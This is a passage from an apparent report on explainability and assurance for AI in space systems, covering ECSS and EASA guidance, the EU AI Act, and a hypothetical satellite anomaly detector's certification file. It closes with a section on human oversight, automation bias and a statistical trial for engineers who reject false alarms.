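Space engineers often look to aviation, which has more experience certifying software that lives depend on. ECSS takes many of its definitions from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), including two meanings of explainability. The first is the information needed to make a model understandable, and the second is understandable information for the user about how the system reached its result.

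An attribution for one alarm mainly helps an engineer understand that alarm. An assessor who wants to understand the detector as a whole needs evidence of how it behaves more generally, including in conditions that have not produced an alarm. This matters for compliance because a supplier could provide attributions that satisfy the engineer but give the assessor almost nothing.

EASA also classifies AI by how much it does without people. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works together with one, and level 3 AI acts with more autonomy. A ground-based anomaly detector that only advises engineers would normally be at level 1, and a lander that navigates by itself would be at level 3. EASA's concept paper on machine learning guidance covers levels 1 and 2, so a space agency could borrow from it more easily for the detector than for the lander.

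None of this makes aviation rules binding on spacecraft. Even in aviation, the AI Act works indirectly. Only a few of its articles apply to AI in aircraft, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the wording that the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts implementing acts on AI safety components in aviation. The amendments add a paragraph with this wording to seven articles of the aviation regulation.

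This arrangement lets the aviation authorities keep their own certification system. It would be a good model for space, because an authority that understands spacecraft could decide what oversight means when a radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. For now, a space agency that wants something similar has to put it in its contracts.

The main space treaties bind states, but they were written long before machine learning was widely used. Tricco, Almenar and colleagues, in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective* (2025), ask how AI fits with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 Liability Convention. One difficulty is what "fault" means when software replaces a human decision. If two satellites collide, for example, it may be unclear whether the fault lies with the operator who accepted the model's advice or the developer who trained the model.

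The treaties set no duty to explain a model's outputs, but explanations could be useful evidence in such a dispute. They might show, for example, that an avoidance model ignored one satellite's position. Investigators could test this more reliably by running the stored model on the original inputs, then changing the position to see whether the output changes. They need the operator to have kept the model and the inputs, so good records matter more here than an explanation made at the time.

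### The documents for one anomaly detector

A hypothetical case shows how much of an assessor's file could come from attribution reports. A company in the EU operates an Earth observation satellite and sells images to farmers and an army. It buys an anomaly detector for its control centre. The detector reads telemetry on the ground and raises alarms, but cannot send commands.

The AI Act covers the detector despite the army's purchases, because its use is not exclusively military. The detector is probably not high-risk, since it does not protect a listed kind of infrastructure or form part of a listed product. The company must support its staff's understanding of AI. Beyond that, the documents it has to produce depend mostly on its contracts and its own policy. The company decides to follow the ECSS handbook.

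The company first has to work out how critical the detector is. ECSS recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects. The detector's possible failures include giving no output, giving a wrong or late one, and receiving too little data or values outside the expected range. Engineers then rate the severity of each failure's worst effect. Loss of the mission counts as "critical", the second most severe of four levels.

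Suppose a slow fault in a fuel heater would end the mission if nobody noticed it. If the company relies on the detector alone to catch the fault, the detector belongs in category B. The detector can drop to category C if hardware, other software or an operational procedure compensates for a missed alarm. Any software used for this must meet category B.

The existing limit checks are not enough, because they miss slow faults like this one, which the company bought the detector to catch. The company therefore needs a procedure, such as having an engineer review the heater's curves every day. If it later drops the review to save money, the detector returns to category B, even though its software has not changed. Explanations do not affect the category, because a missed fault produces no alarm to explain.

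The next step is to assemble the file. The first column of this table draws on the handbook's advice, and the last marks what a set of attribution reports would supply:

| Document | What the assessor learns from it | Supplied by attribution reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and operating conditions | Which faults, orbits and modes the detector is for | No |
| FMEA and criticality category | What happens if it fails | No |
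| Data record | Where the telemetry came from, who labelled it and what it leaves out | No |
| Record of model selection | Which simpler models the team tried, and why it rejected them | No |
| Performance tests | How many faults it catches and how many alarms are wrong, by mode and season | No |
| Robustness tests | How it responds to noise, unfamiliar data and attacks | No |
| Study of unintended behaviour | Whether it responds to inputs it should ignore | **In part** |
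| Explainability assessment | Whether people can understand the model and its outputs | **In part** |
| Check of the installed software | Whether it gives the same outputs as the trained model | No |
| Compensating measures | How engineers would notice a missed fault | No |
| Instructions and training for operators | How to interpret an alarm and when to doubt it | **In part** |
| Monitoring plan and logs | How the team would notice that performance was falling | No |
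| Update plan | How the team tests a new version and returns to the old one | No |

Attribution reports contribute to three of the 13 documents but complete none of them. For the study of unintended behaviour, they can show that the sun sensor ranks high in the attributions for battery alarms, but the team also has to change the sensor's readings and check whether the alarms change. The explainability assessment requires evidence that the explanations are faithful and that engineers understand them. The operators' instructions can include worked examples of reports, alongside the error rates and the situations where the detector is unreliable.

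Counting documents gives a minor form the same weight as a major test. The three documents may also be the hardest to produce without explanations, especially for a neural network, which is a good reason to buy an explanation service. But the service cannot replace the other ten documents, and an assessor who had to choose would be better off with performance tests for each mode and season than with any number of explained alarms.

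ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* calls for evidence on the data, the trained model and the model as implemented in software. The implemented model can differ from the trained one because engineers may remove some of its connections or store its numbers less precisely to fit it onto a small computer. ECSS recommends that the smaller version be evaluated and tested again. Explanations of the original could be wrong for the smaller version, so a supplier would need to produce them again too.

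Retraining creates the same problem on the ground, because explanations of the old version may not fit the new one. ECSS describes one update method in which the new version runs beside the old one, but the system uses only the old version's outputs. During that time, the team could compare the two versions' alarms and explanations. It should also keep earlier stable versions so that investigators can reproduce a suspicious output. An explanation filed without the version number, the input data and the settings of the explanation method would be almost useless to them.

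The company could reasonably ask its supplier for explanations on these terms. They would give its engineers a useful tool and the assessor some evidence. If the supplier instead advertised the reports as proof of compliance, the company should ask which clause they satisfy and what else that clause requires.

### Explanations and the duty of human oversight

Proponents have a stronger argument when they connect explanations to human oversight. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or override that output. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account. A person who sees only "anomaly: 0.93" would struggle to do any of this, and an explanation could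 help them start.

ECSS supports the same connection when it singles out systems with a human in the loop. It also treats human review itself as a possible safeguard. For example, a person could veto a launch plan calculated by software, though this is a poor safeguard if the person cannot tell a good plan from a bad one.

But Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias, which some explanations made worse in the experiments with doctors and untrained people. A persuasive report could therefore help overseers interpret the output, as the article requires, but also worsen their automation bias. A supplier who cites Article 14 should show what happens when the system is wrong, not only that users like the reports.

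An engineer overseeing a detector may also need evidence from outside the model, such as a manoeuvre schedule that shows a wheel alarm is false. Seeing that schedule could help the engineer more than an accurate attribution, even though the schedule explains nothing about the detector. When a lander acts in seconds, people can oversee it only by setting limits beforehand and reviewing its actions afterwards.

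A space agency does not have to wait for the Act to apply before it tests this. It could write into the contract that engineers using the reports must reject at least 80 per cent of false alarms, and then mix known false alarms with real faults in a trial. If their true rejection rate were only 80 per cent, the chance of rejecting 14 false alarms in a row would be

$$0.8^{14}\approx0.044$$

Correctly rejecting all 14 alarms would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If the engineers wrongly accepted one, they would need to reject 21 out of 22. The alarms should be spread across several engineers and operating modes, because one expert's judgements of 14 similar alarms would be weak evidence of how the night shift would perform. The agency would also need to set a minimum acceptance rate for real faults, or engineers could pass by rejecting every alarm.
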